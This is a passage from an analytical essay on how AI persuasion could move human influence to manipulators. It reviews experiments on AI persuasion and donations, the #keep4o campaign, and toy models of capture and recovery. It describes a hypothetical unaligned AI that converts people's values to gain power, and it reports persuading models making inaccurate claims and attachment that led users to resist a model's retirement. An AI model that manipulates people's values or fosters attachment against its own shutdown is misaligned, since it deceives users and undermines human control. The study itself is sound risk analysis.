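| People with settled values who block messages | Hardly | Hardly | Missing good reasons to change |
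| People still deciding, in open contact | Yes | Yes | Exposure to manipulation |
| People still deciding, in isolation | Hardly | Only by their own reflection | Loss of company and of other people's ideas |

### Influence lost to an AI and influence lost to other people

When the paperclip AI captures a human principal, humans effectively lose that person's influence. If it wins over one of the 99 human groups, goals that humans hold independently of the AI direct 98% of resources, and the AI's goal directs 2%. This contradicts the strategy-stealing assumption, because the AI has gained flexible influence through a strategy that no human group can use against it.

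Manipulation may not change who legally owns the wealth. Ruth's savings would still be in her name if she came to care only about paperclips, so a count of human-owned wealth would miss the loss. Counting influence by the goal it serves and by who put that goal there is more accurate. The AI can also gain by changing beliefs alone, as when people give it their money because they wrongly think it will look after them.

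When one human group captures another's influence, humans still hold 99% of all influence. Suppose 30 of the 99 groups come to want a universe of maximum complexity. The narrow assumption can still be true, because humans have kept pace with the unaligned AI. But nearly a third of human influence now serves an ideology that those groups might have rejected if they had thought about it without interference. The stronger claim, that the world turns out acceptably if humans keep their share, may be false even though no AI has gained any influence.

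*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, suggests that the bigger risks from persuasive technology may come from this second kind of case. People might solve alignment in a narrow sense but still lack the philosophical competence to stop persuasion from distorting how they work out their values.

Whether that counts as a loss depends partly on how the groups changed their minds. Christiano endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, and he doesn't want to count every change of mind as a loss. He compares persuasion with the change of values between generations. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little hope of fulfilling them, but one who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to make sure that civilization did nothing rash. Christiano leans towards trusting his successors in the same way,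 because his own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next. As a first guess, he is perhaps ten times less worried about this than about other kinds of value change.

He extends some of this sympathy to people influenced by increasingly sophisticated arguments, since his own views also owe something to arguments and pressures he wouldn't endorse. But he thinks the comparison weakens as technology takes people further from familiar conditions. If a brute-force search found an argument that convinced someone to maximize the complexity of the future, he wouldn't conclude that the change was probably fine.

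His position therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Influence sometimes shifts between people because someone has learned something, and those who lose it may have little to complain about. Searching for whatever words will convert someone is different, because the search would select those words whether or not they gave anyone a good reason to change their mind.

### When a majority can stop a manipulator

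Christiano also replies that a large majority can stop a minority. If 99 groups learned that the paperclip AI was converting their members, they could cut off its electricity, seize its computers or ban it from talking to people. They could also copy some of its methods, such as favouring people who share their values.

This reply is strong against most attacks by a party with 1% of resources, but weaker against persuasion, because captured principals leave the majority and take their AIs with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manipulator's cause starts with 1% of all influence and that its share doubles every year as each captured principal's AI joins the campaign. The share reaches 8% after three years, 32% after five and 64% after six. If the others need two thirds of all influence to stop the manipulator, they can still do so after five years but not after six. If they need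 two years to notice the campaign and agree on a response, they have to start by the time the manipulator has 8%. If they need four years, they have to start by the time the manipulator has 2%.

The campaign would probably slow down as it ran out of people who were easy to convert. It would also be much slower if converts didn't help recruit others. A manipulator who started at 1% and gained one percentage point a year would leave the same two-thirds majority 32 years to act. A majority can act in time if conversion is slow, or if it detects the campaign early and has already agreed what to do. It may act too late if converts recruit quickly and the campaign looks like ordinary argument at first, as it probably would because manipulation is hard to detect.

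The manipulator could also block its opponents without converting a third of the world to its real cause. After five years, when they hold 68% of all influence, it could do so by persuading people with just 2% of all influence that the campaign was harmless. It could block them even sooner by concentrating on regulators, newspaper editors and anyone else likely to organize resistance.

One commenter on Christiano's essay compared copying to a duel between equally fast gunfighters. By the time a gunfighter sees his opponent shoot first, it is too late to copy him. Another reader replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, and either gunfighter could have shot first. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means people have to prepare before they see an attack. Delay is especially harmful with persuasion because a captured group no longer wants to strike back.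 The first commenter added that 99% of the world can't stop an opponent it doesn't know about.

Agreements can help if all the parties would rather not fight. Carlsmith distinguishes contests that leave everyone worse off, which all the parties have an interest in ending, from contests that give one side a built-in advantage. Two charities that spend half their budgets poaching each other's donors would both gain from a truce. A group with an unusually persuasive ideology, or an AI with no principal for others to manipulate, has much less reason to accept a truce, so the others would have to impose one. The side with the advantage may also hurry to use it before they can do so.

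Stopping the spread of an ideology among humans is harder still. An unaligned AI is an identifiable opponent, and most people would agree that it has no right to convert them. Supporters of maximum complexity are fellow citizens, and some of them may have reached their view by careful thought. A majority that wanted to stop them would have to decide which ideas people may spread and by what means. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, but he fears such control could produce tyranny or stagnation. The majority might also be the manipulator. If 70 of the 99 human groups set out to convert the other 29, there would be no larger coalition to stop them.

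## How well can today's AI systems change what people want?

To capture Henrik's fund, the director has to get Henrik to want the institute's success for its own sake, keep wanting it for years, hold to it when his friends argue for bed nets, and send the money. An experiment can find one of these effects without the others. Most research on AI persuasion measures how much a conversation changes people's agreement with a statement, which is a weaker effect than any of these.

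Almost all the useful evidence is recent. When Beth Barnes published *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021, an AI system built for debating still couldn't match professional debaters.

### How far one conversation moves an attitude

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked by text with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

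The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further than the comparison group, while an older version of GPT-4o moved them 8.6 points further. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points on average, and would move people who started out opposed 26.5 points.

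These figures don't show whether AI persuades better than the people a political campaign or charity could already hire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants in total. Three of the experiments were about attitudes to ten British policy questions. Participants talked with either a human persuader or a recent model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, without being told which. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

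To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 laypeople and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare for weeks. Forty-three of these debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Everyone except the randomly recruited laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

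| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI typically moved people by about 13 points, for example from 40 to 53. None of the laypeople or debaters reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the groups of humans.

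The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. There was no sign in the experiments that the AI used a technique humans lack.

### New beliefs or new values?

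An attitude to a policy depends on beliefs and values. If a participant comes to favour a new railway line because an AI tells her it would halve her journey to work, she has changed only a belief.

Much of the persuasion in these experiments was probably of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies in the 2025 study, and telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the instructions only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that engage more closely with a person's values did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

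The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups of human and AI persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why claims persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a long list might just make the case look strong.

The best-documented form of AI persuasion is therefore more like the property company's story about Ruth's street closing to traffic than its agents' months of friendship with her. Ruth's AI can check that kind of story for false claims. In the combinations that the 2025 study estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of the persuading AI's claims were inaccurate. In the 2026 study, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. People seem to need help spotting falsehoods,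 and an AI that serves them can provide it.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI also changed people's moral stance. A new moral stance is closer to a new value than a new opinion about railways is, but it can still rest on a belief about consequences. Someone who decides that eating fish is wrong may have objected to causing pain all along and only now learned that fish feel it.

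Researchers could test whether a new attitude depends on the factual claims behind it by correcting those claims and seeing whether the attitude lasts. The attitude experiments didn't do this before participants gave their final ratings, so they show that AI can change political opinions, but not how much of that change would remain after a correction.

### How much remains after a month, or ten

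In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their own attitude experiments to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

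So about six sevenths of the AI's effect had gone. The size of the remaining effect is uncertain, since it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers hadn't registered their plan for the follow-up in advance. But if participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the effect would probably not have lasted for months.

The two follow-ups together suggest that the fading slows down. If 40% of the remaining shift survived each month, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. Instead, 1.9 points remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but most of the change seems to disappear early and a small part stays.

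A shift of two points out of a hundred wouldn't redirect Henrik's fund unless he was already nearly undecided between the institute and the bed nets. But a manipulator could keep talking to him. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 12 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift would eventually settle at 20 points just after each conversation and 8 points just before the next. This assumes that the effects add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future work. Henrik might equally get bored, or the manipulator might run out of new things to tell him.

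Even if repetition worked, a manipulator would gain less from a shift that had to be renewed every month than from a lasting conversion. Clare Bronfman continued to support Raniere after his arrest and conviction. Someone whose support depended on regular arguments would withdraw it soon after the arguments stopped, though they might already have signed the money away.

### Hearing the other side

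To stay captured, a person also has to resist arguments from friends, critics and perhaps their own AI. In the attitude experiments, nobody presented the opposing case to participants before they gave their ratings. Some participants must have encountered opposing arguments in the months before the follow-up, but the researchers can't tell how much of the fading came from those arguments and how much from forgetting.

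A person misled by one AI may be open to correction by another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories and others in which chatbots talked people out of them. In the first set, a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs. Those were beliefs about facts, though, and a change of values might be harder to undo.

Another approach is to compare AI's influence with that of a process in which people hear both sides. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses policy proposals in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organizers record the participants' views before and after. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took 65 proposals from four such American polls and had 4,088 Americans discuss them with one of six AI models. The researchers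 set the models up as discussion partners and didn't tell them to argue for anything. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a comparison.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. There was no such pattern among the people who had talked about travel, so chatting with an AI was not enough to produce it. The six models influenced people in very similar ways, although participants liked some much better than others.

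Deliberation in the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, whereas the conversations with AI left the gap between them about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary AI models, which seem to push people roughly where a fair discussion would. It tells us less about manipulation, because the models weren't trying to manipulate anyone. Even with agreement on average, an AI could match the polls on 64 proposals and mislead people about the one its owner cared about. Also, 34 of the 65 proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, which is quite different from the things people live for.

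### Getting people to give money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK and Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, could persuade people to donate to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered them the same prizes as before. They told the AI to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. The conversations typically lasted ten minutes, after which each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

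Compared with a group that had discussed something unrelated, participants who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, a little over three times the increase. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The ratio is less certain than the gap of 14.7 pence because the comparison group had only 341 people. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. If the gap stayed the same, the AI would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the low end of that range and little more than twice as effective at the high end. The AI still clearly raised more than experienced professionals working for a cause they knew well.

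The extra donations were small, totaling about £325 from the 1,528 people who talked with the AI and £67 from the 1,019 who talked with the canvassers. Participants could give at most £1, while the firm's real donors had given about £36 each. Participants were also giving away a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than savings.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice, and no longer detected any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. If the AI had given people a lasting devotion to Save the Children, the effect should have appeared again when donating cost them so little. The experiment is best read as evidence that AI can prompt a single generous act. Most people presumably already wanted children to be safe, and the AI gave them a reason to act on that wish at once.

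In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign a petition, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations to the organization behind the petition rose by 8 pence in the first experiment.

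The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but its effect on actions was mainly among people who already did. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Across models and strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, though, they could have missed a modest one.

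Getting sympathizers to act helps a campaign, but it doesn't capture them. If Henrik had always rather liked the institute, an AI might get him to send it £50 this week, but his fund would still buy nets. The AI conversation also had little effect on how much effort participants made. When they could raise more money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, it added only 2.3 clicks, and even that result depended partly on one petition about child poverty.

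Someone newly persuaded to agree with a cause may never support it, because that takes the effort of finding a website and filling in a form. A capable AI that serves its user's current preferences would do both. Changes of attitude that come to nothing today could then have practical consequences, although an AI that asked before making large gifts would prevent many that came from passing enthusiasm.

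### What turns up in ordinary use

Experiments test what AI can do when told to persuade, while records of everyday conversations can show whether people's judgement suffers without any such instruction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, so the company was partly studying its own product.

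AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model screened out plainly irrelevant ones, such as technical work, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. In a sample that people also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one point of the human ones.

The ratings covered three ways in which a conversation could distort someone's judgement:

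- The AI could encourage false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user could leave moral judgements to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- The user could hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the AI had written word for word.

Most of the study measures the risk of such distortion rather than distortion itself. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. Risks rated moderate or worse were much more common in some areas of life, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

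Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed. Others had sent messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it because the words didn't sound like them. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted.

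That zero could miss real cases, because the method relies on what users say. For values and actions, it looks for regret and resentment, such as a user saying they should have trusted their own instinct. A person whose values have changed completely has no such regret. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they would miss a change that took months. They think their figures are probably lower limits.

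Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than usual. Because developers use such ratings to train their models, they might encourage this kind of influence without meaning to. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with at least a moderate risk also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of users leaving feedback may have changed.

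### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In the field evidence, protests by GPT-4o users come closest to showing that an AI system gave people a new value. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o, which it removed for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, despite further protests.

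*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for example in a creative business. Many users also objected to having the choice taken away, and Lai argues that this turned private disappointment into a public campaign for users' rights.

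The campaign to keep GPT-4o continued after the first shock. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. People's reasons for wanting to keep the model included the relationship they had built with it through long use, and doubts that the newer models were an adequate replacement or that OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

Some of these people apparently cared about the survival of one particular piece of software, which they can't have cared about before it existed. They gave their time to the cause, and in August 2025 they helped change a large company's policy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of successive GPT models, relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, and that this makes the attachment itself a safety concern.

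But nobody has shown that anyone deliberately created the attachment. OpenAI wanted to retire the model, and the campaign was a nuisance to the company. At most, the campaign and the Claude conversations show that AI can gain influence over people as a by-product of being agreeable and useful, and neither is evidence of an adversary.

The campaign's size is also easy to overstate. The posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and people who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users. Some may have exaggerated their grief for effect. People also valued companionship long before AI, so a person who mourns GPT-4o may have wanted company and understanding all along and unexpectedly found them in a chatbot.

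### Reasons to expect limits

Dai feared a search for inputs that make human values fail, and part of the 2025 study resembles one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading AI produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The institute's AI would do much the same if it practised on thousands of donors.

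The search made openly available models only 2.3 points more persuasive, and the leading commercial ones about 0.6 points more. The researchers think a better search would achieve more, because theirs just chose between replies written under the same instructions. Still, their search found no argument that came close to reliably reversing people's opinions.

Other supposed advantages of AI were also modest. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. The newer models in the 2026 study moved people about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for the best unmodified model in the 2025 study and an estimated 15.9 for the best combination of methods in that study, although the two studies used different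 issues and instructions. These gains are small for a manipulator hoping a larger model will succeed where a smaller one failed. The 2026 experiments ended in May, so they don't cover models released since then.

Training methods may matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. The search also raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A low ceiling on persuasion would limit everyone, but if the ceiling is high, people with little money may be able to approach it too.

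The experimental conditions also favoured the persuader. Participants had volunteered, were paid about £12 an hour and stayed for the whole conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the 2026 attitude experiments. Outside a survey, most people would leave. Participants also had little reason to be wary, since they could lose no more than a pound. Henrik would think harder about $10 million, and he would have friends to consult and an AI that could check the claims. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

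Getting people's attention is a greater obstacle to persuading a population than to persuading one rich man. An advertiser has a few seconds with each of a million people, whereas the director can justify spending a year on Henrik. Knowing that they are dealing with AI may not make people more guarded either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

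In other ways the experiments may underestimate what a determined manipulator could do. The participants had no prior relationship with the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. Some of the users who campaigned for GPT-4o had confided in it for months, but no one was using their trust to win them over to a cause. None of these studies combined a trusting relationship with a deliberate attempt to persuade, as a company would if it ran a popular AI companion and wanted its users' money or votes.

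## How much human influence could be lost this way?

No study appears to have measured how much influence manipulators gain by changing people's values, or how much they would gain if most people had faithful AIs. The persuasion experiments measured opinions and small donations. The few numbers from the debate between Dai, Christiano and Shah are guesses about broader or slightly different losses.

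The two simple models below can at least illustrate what the leak depends on. The leak is the share of all influence that passes from human principals to manipulators through value change. The models don't come from the literature, and their inputs are invented. Both start from Christiano's opening case, in which a manipulator holds 1% of influence and everyone else holds 99%.

### A single campaign

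Suppose the manipulator runs one campaign and then stops. The leak is

human share × share reachable × chance of value change × share of influence that follows and is not recovered.

The share reachable is the fraction of human influence held by people the manipulator can reach. The chance of value change is the probability that the campaign converts one of them. The last factor accounts for converts who give only part of their influence to the new cause, and for those who change their minds before they have used it.

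If the manipulator can reach half of human influence, converts a tenth of that, and keeps half of what the converts control, the leak is

0.99 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5% of all influence. Humans still hold 96.5%, so this is a small loss for humanity. But the manipulator has grown from 1% to about 3.5%, and it can put the gain into its next campaign.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the manipulator reaches 20% of human influence, converts 2% of that and keeps 20% of what is converted, the loss is 0.08% of human influence. If the three figures are 90%, 30% and 80%, the loss is 21.6%. Neither set of inputs is absurd, yet the second loss is 270 times as large as the first.

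Small losses also add up over repeated campaigns. If humans lost 2.5% of their remaining influence in each campaign, they would have 77% of all influence after ten campaigns and only half after 27. This is optimistic because it leaves out any improvement in the manipulator's persuasion as it grows.

### When captured people recruit others

A captured principal's AI can join the campaign, as Ruth's did when it began working on other shopkeepers. To include this, let m be the manipulator's own share, which stays at 1%, and let c be the share held by captured principals. The captured share changes each year at the rate

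dc/dt = k(m + c)(1 − m − c) − δc.

The first part of the equation describes new captures. The influence working for the manipulator's cause is m + c, and the influence still free of it is 1 − m − c. Captures depend on both, because a campaign needs recruiters and people to recruit. The capture rate, k, measures how effective the recruiters are. When k is 0.20 a year and nearly all influence is still free, each percentage point of influence behind the cause captures about 0.2 points more a year.

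The second part, δc, describes recovery. Every year, people holding a fraction δ of the captured influence abandon the manipulator's values and take their influence back. If δ is 0.15 a year, the average capture lasts a little under seven years. The manipulator keeps its own 1% throughout, because its goal doesn't change.

The table gives the share that the manipulator and its captured principals hold together.

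| Capture rate (k) | Recovery rate (δ) | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 2.1% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.5% | 11% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 4.3% | 48% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 6.9% | 80% | 100% |

The inputs in the first two rows differ only modestly, but the final share is nearly eight times as large in the second. The explanation is the same as for diseases that people can catch repeatedly, which epidemiologists model with almost the same equation. While most people are still free, a captured principal captures about k/δ times their own influence before recovering. This ratio is 0.75 in the first row, so each wave of converts is smaller than the last, and the campaign depends on what the manipulator adds directly. In the second row it is 1.33, so each wave is larger than the last until too few people are left to convert.

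The final share depends only on the ratio of k to δ. Starting from the second row, either halving the capture rate or doubling the recovery rate would reduce the final share from 28% to 2.8%. In this model, helping people reconsider after they have been won over is therefore as effective in the long run as making them harder to win over. The manipulator in the third row is less persuasive than the one in the second, but it ends with everything because its converts never recover.

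The recovery rate could also fall without anyone getting better at converting strangers. In a discussion of persuasion tools, one participant expected many people to use them on themselves, to strengthen their faith in an ideology they already held. Another pointed out that the tools might make each ideology "stickier" without much changing the number of ideologies. If this lowered the recovery rate in the first row from 0.20 to 0.12, the final share would rise from 3.6% to 23%.

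It might be hard to tell early on which row described the world. After ten years the first two rows differ by only 1.4 percentage points, which is probably less than the error in any measurement of captured influence.

### How far to trust these figures

The persuasion experiments suggest that people recover from an ordinary change of opinion much faster than the table assumes, since losing six sevenths of an effect within ten months corresponds to a recovery rate above 2 a year. At that rate, a manipulator's campaign would keep growing only if each point of influence captured more than two others a year. But somebody who has come to want a cause for its own sake may hold on to it far longer than somebody whose opinion of a railway policy has shifted by 13 points, and no experiment has measured how long.

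In the model, everyone is also equally easy to convert. Suppose instead that half of human influence belongs to people whom nobody can convert, as in the one-off model, and that recruiters waste half their effort on them. With the rates in the second row, the manipulator's side would then settle at 2.8% rather than 28%. The unreachable half would protect the rest, much as vaccinated people slow an infection, though a skilled manipulator would learn to avoid them and so weaken that protection.

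People would learn too. Someone who has recovered once may be harder to capture again, and friends who watched it happen may become more careful. If the others noticed the campaign, they might act together to stop it. The model includes neither learning nor collective action, so its figures for later decades are probably too high if people respond well. Manipulators may also improve with practice, which would make the figures too low.

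Several manipulators could capture more influence in total than one could, but they would compete for the same people and convert each other's followers. No single cause would necessarily dominate, but a growing share of the world's influence might serve aims that nobody had chosen in good conditions.

The model also assumes that recovery is complete. If Henrik abandons the institute after seven years, the equation counts his whole $10 million as recovered, even though the institute may have spent most of it. On the other hand, the model leaves out that captured people may become poor. If Ruth neglects her bakeries while her uncaptured rivals keep investing, her share of all influence will shrink, which limits the manipulator much as a higher recovery rate would.

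These omissions bias the answer in different directions, so there is no simple correction. The percentages are not reliable forecasts. The more reliable result is that a small change in the balance between capture and recovery can turn a minor loss into a very large one.

### When a few people hold most of the influence

Both models measure influence rather than the number of people, and influence is very unequally distributed. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001% of adults, fewer than 60,000 people, own about three times as much wealth as the poorer half, nearly three billion adults. On average, a third of this richest group, or fewer than 20,000 people, owns about as much as the entire poorer half.

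To allow for such differences, the one-off model needs a separate calculation for each person:

leak = Σ wᵢ rᵢ pᵢ fᵢ.

For person i, w is the share of all influence they hold, r is the chance that the manipulator can reach them, p is the chance of converting them once reached, and f is the fraction of their influence that follows and isn't recovered. The earlier product is correct if r, p and f are unrelated to w and to each other. But a manipulator has good reason to work hardest on the people with the most influence, which would make these quantities related.

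Suppose ten people each direct 2% of the world's influence, mostly through the AI systems they control, and eight billion others share the remaining 79% equally. Each of the ten then has as much influence as about 200 million of the others. If the manipulator targeted only these ten, captured five of them and kept half of those five people's influence, it would gain 5% of all influence. That is twice the leak from the earlier campaign, which had to reach half the world.

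Even if the manipulator makes no special effort, concentration makes the outcome depend more on luck. In the one-off model, each person has a 5% chance of being reached and converted. Among millions of people, the successes and failures average out, but among ten, there is a 60% chance that the manipulator captures nobody and a 40% chance that it captures at least one. Capturing one would add another 1% of all influence, doubling the manipulator's influence.

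Some powerful people also affect how easy everyone else is to persuade. If the manipulator captured the owner of a popular AI assistant, the owner could have the assistant promote the manipulator's cause to its users. In the repeated model, this would raise k as well as c. One participant in the discussion of persuasion tools thought they would give a significant advantage to ideologies that controlled the technology platforms.

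Powerful people may be harder to capture. They can pay for better protection and are used to flattery from strangers. Many also direct resources they don't own. If a chief executive suddenly devoted the company's computers to a strange cause, the board, shareholders, employees or perhaps a court could restore the old policy. These safeguards are weaker for a private fortune such as Bronfman's. They would also weaken if a leader could replace employees who might refuse an order with AIs that would obey.

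Even an accurate average of how easily people can be persuaded could give a badly wrong estimate of how much influence would be lost. The loss would depend more on how easily the few thousand people who direct the most wealth and computing power could be persuaded, and the experiments have not studied them.

### How much value goes with the influence

Losing a share of influence need not mean losing an equal share of the future's potential value, because the loss depends on how that influence is used. A paperclip AI would use its share for something that humans regard as nearly worthless, while Ruth's new cause might be merely second-rate.

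A participant in the discussion of persuasion tools suggested comparing the importance of preventing people's values from drifting with that of preventing the extinction of intelligent life whose values have already drifted. Let a future with the right values be worth 1, a future with drifted values be worth v, and an empty future be worth 0. Preventing drift then gains 1 − v, and preventing extinction after drift gains v. If the two tasks are equally important, v is ½. If preventing drift is ten times as important, v is only 1/11, or about 9%. The participant found such a low value very hard to justify, given how unsure people should be about their own moral judgements.

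In the second row of the earlier table, captured principals eventually hold about 27% of all influence. If their new values are half as good as their old ones, the world loses about 13% of its potential value. If they are 1/11 as good, it loses about 24%. The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to influence, which may be wrong. A captured minority could do more harm than calculated if it started a war, or less if the rest of the world could bargain with it.

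### What Dai, Christiano and Shah guessed

In 2021, Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's potential value would be lost because people failed to deliberate correctly. Dai included both people who never "snap out of" a bad idea and people who are persuaded of one and then ask their AIs to make it permanent. The loss seemed very large to Dai, "easily >50%".

Christiano guessed that 10% of human influence would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competition between groups might halve the first figure but would do little about most of the second. He said the borders between these categories were fuzzy. Though more optimistic than Dai, he thought the problem was about as important as AI alignment and received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

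Both estimates include losses from causes other than manipulation, such as people talking themselves into bad ideas, communities reasoning poorly without being manipulated, and questions too hard for anyone to answer well. They also measure lost value rather than lost influence. Manipulation might account for most of Dai's 50% or very little of it, and neither man tried to estimate its share.

They disagreed mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little empirical support for the view that permanent backsliding would be widespread.

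Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence that the backsliding would be permanent, since nobody can see into the far future, but he thought it was already severe. Several people close to him had become sure that the American presidential election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had once trusted with a great deal of his money, now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. Dai also complained that people in local policy debates had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex.

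These anecdotes show that intelligent people can resist correction for months, but not whether they would do so for 30 years. Dai therefore also proposed mechanisms that could keep standards of reasoning from recovering. People choose some beliefs, like clothes, partly to signal who they are, so those standards may drift as fashions do. New technology can also disrupt them unintentionally, as he thought cable news and social media had done. In the past, groups that happened to reason well may have spread their habits by conquest or by becoming rich enough for others to imitate. If AIs took over the competition between groups, nothing might correct the drift.

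In terms of the repeated model, Dai fears that δ is close to zero for many people, while Christiano expects it to stay well above zero unless something prevents recovery. As the table shows, two people who differ in this way could reach very different totals even if they agreed about how persuasive AI would become.

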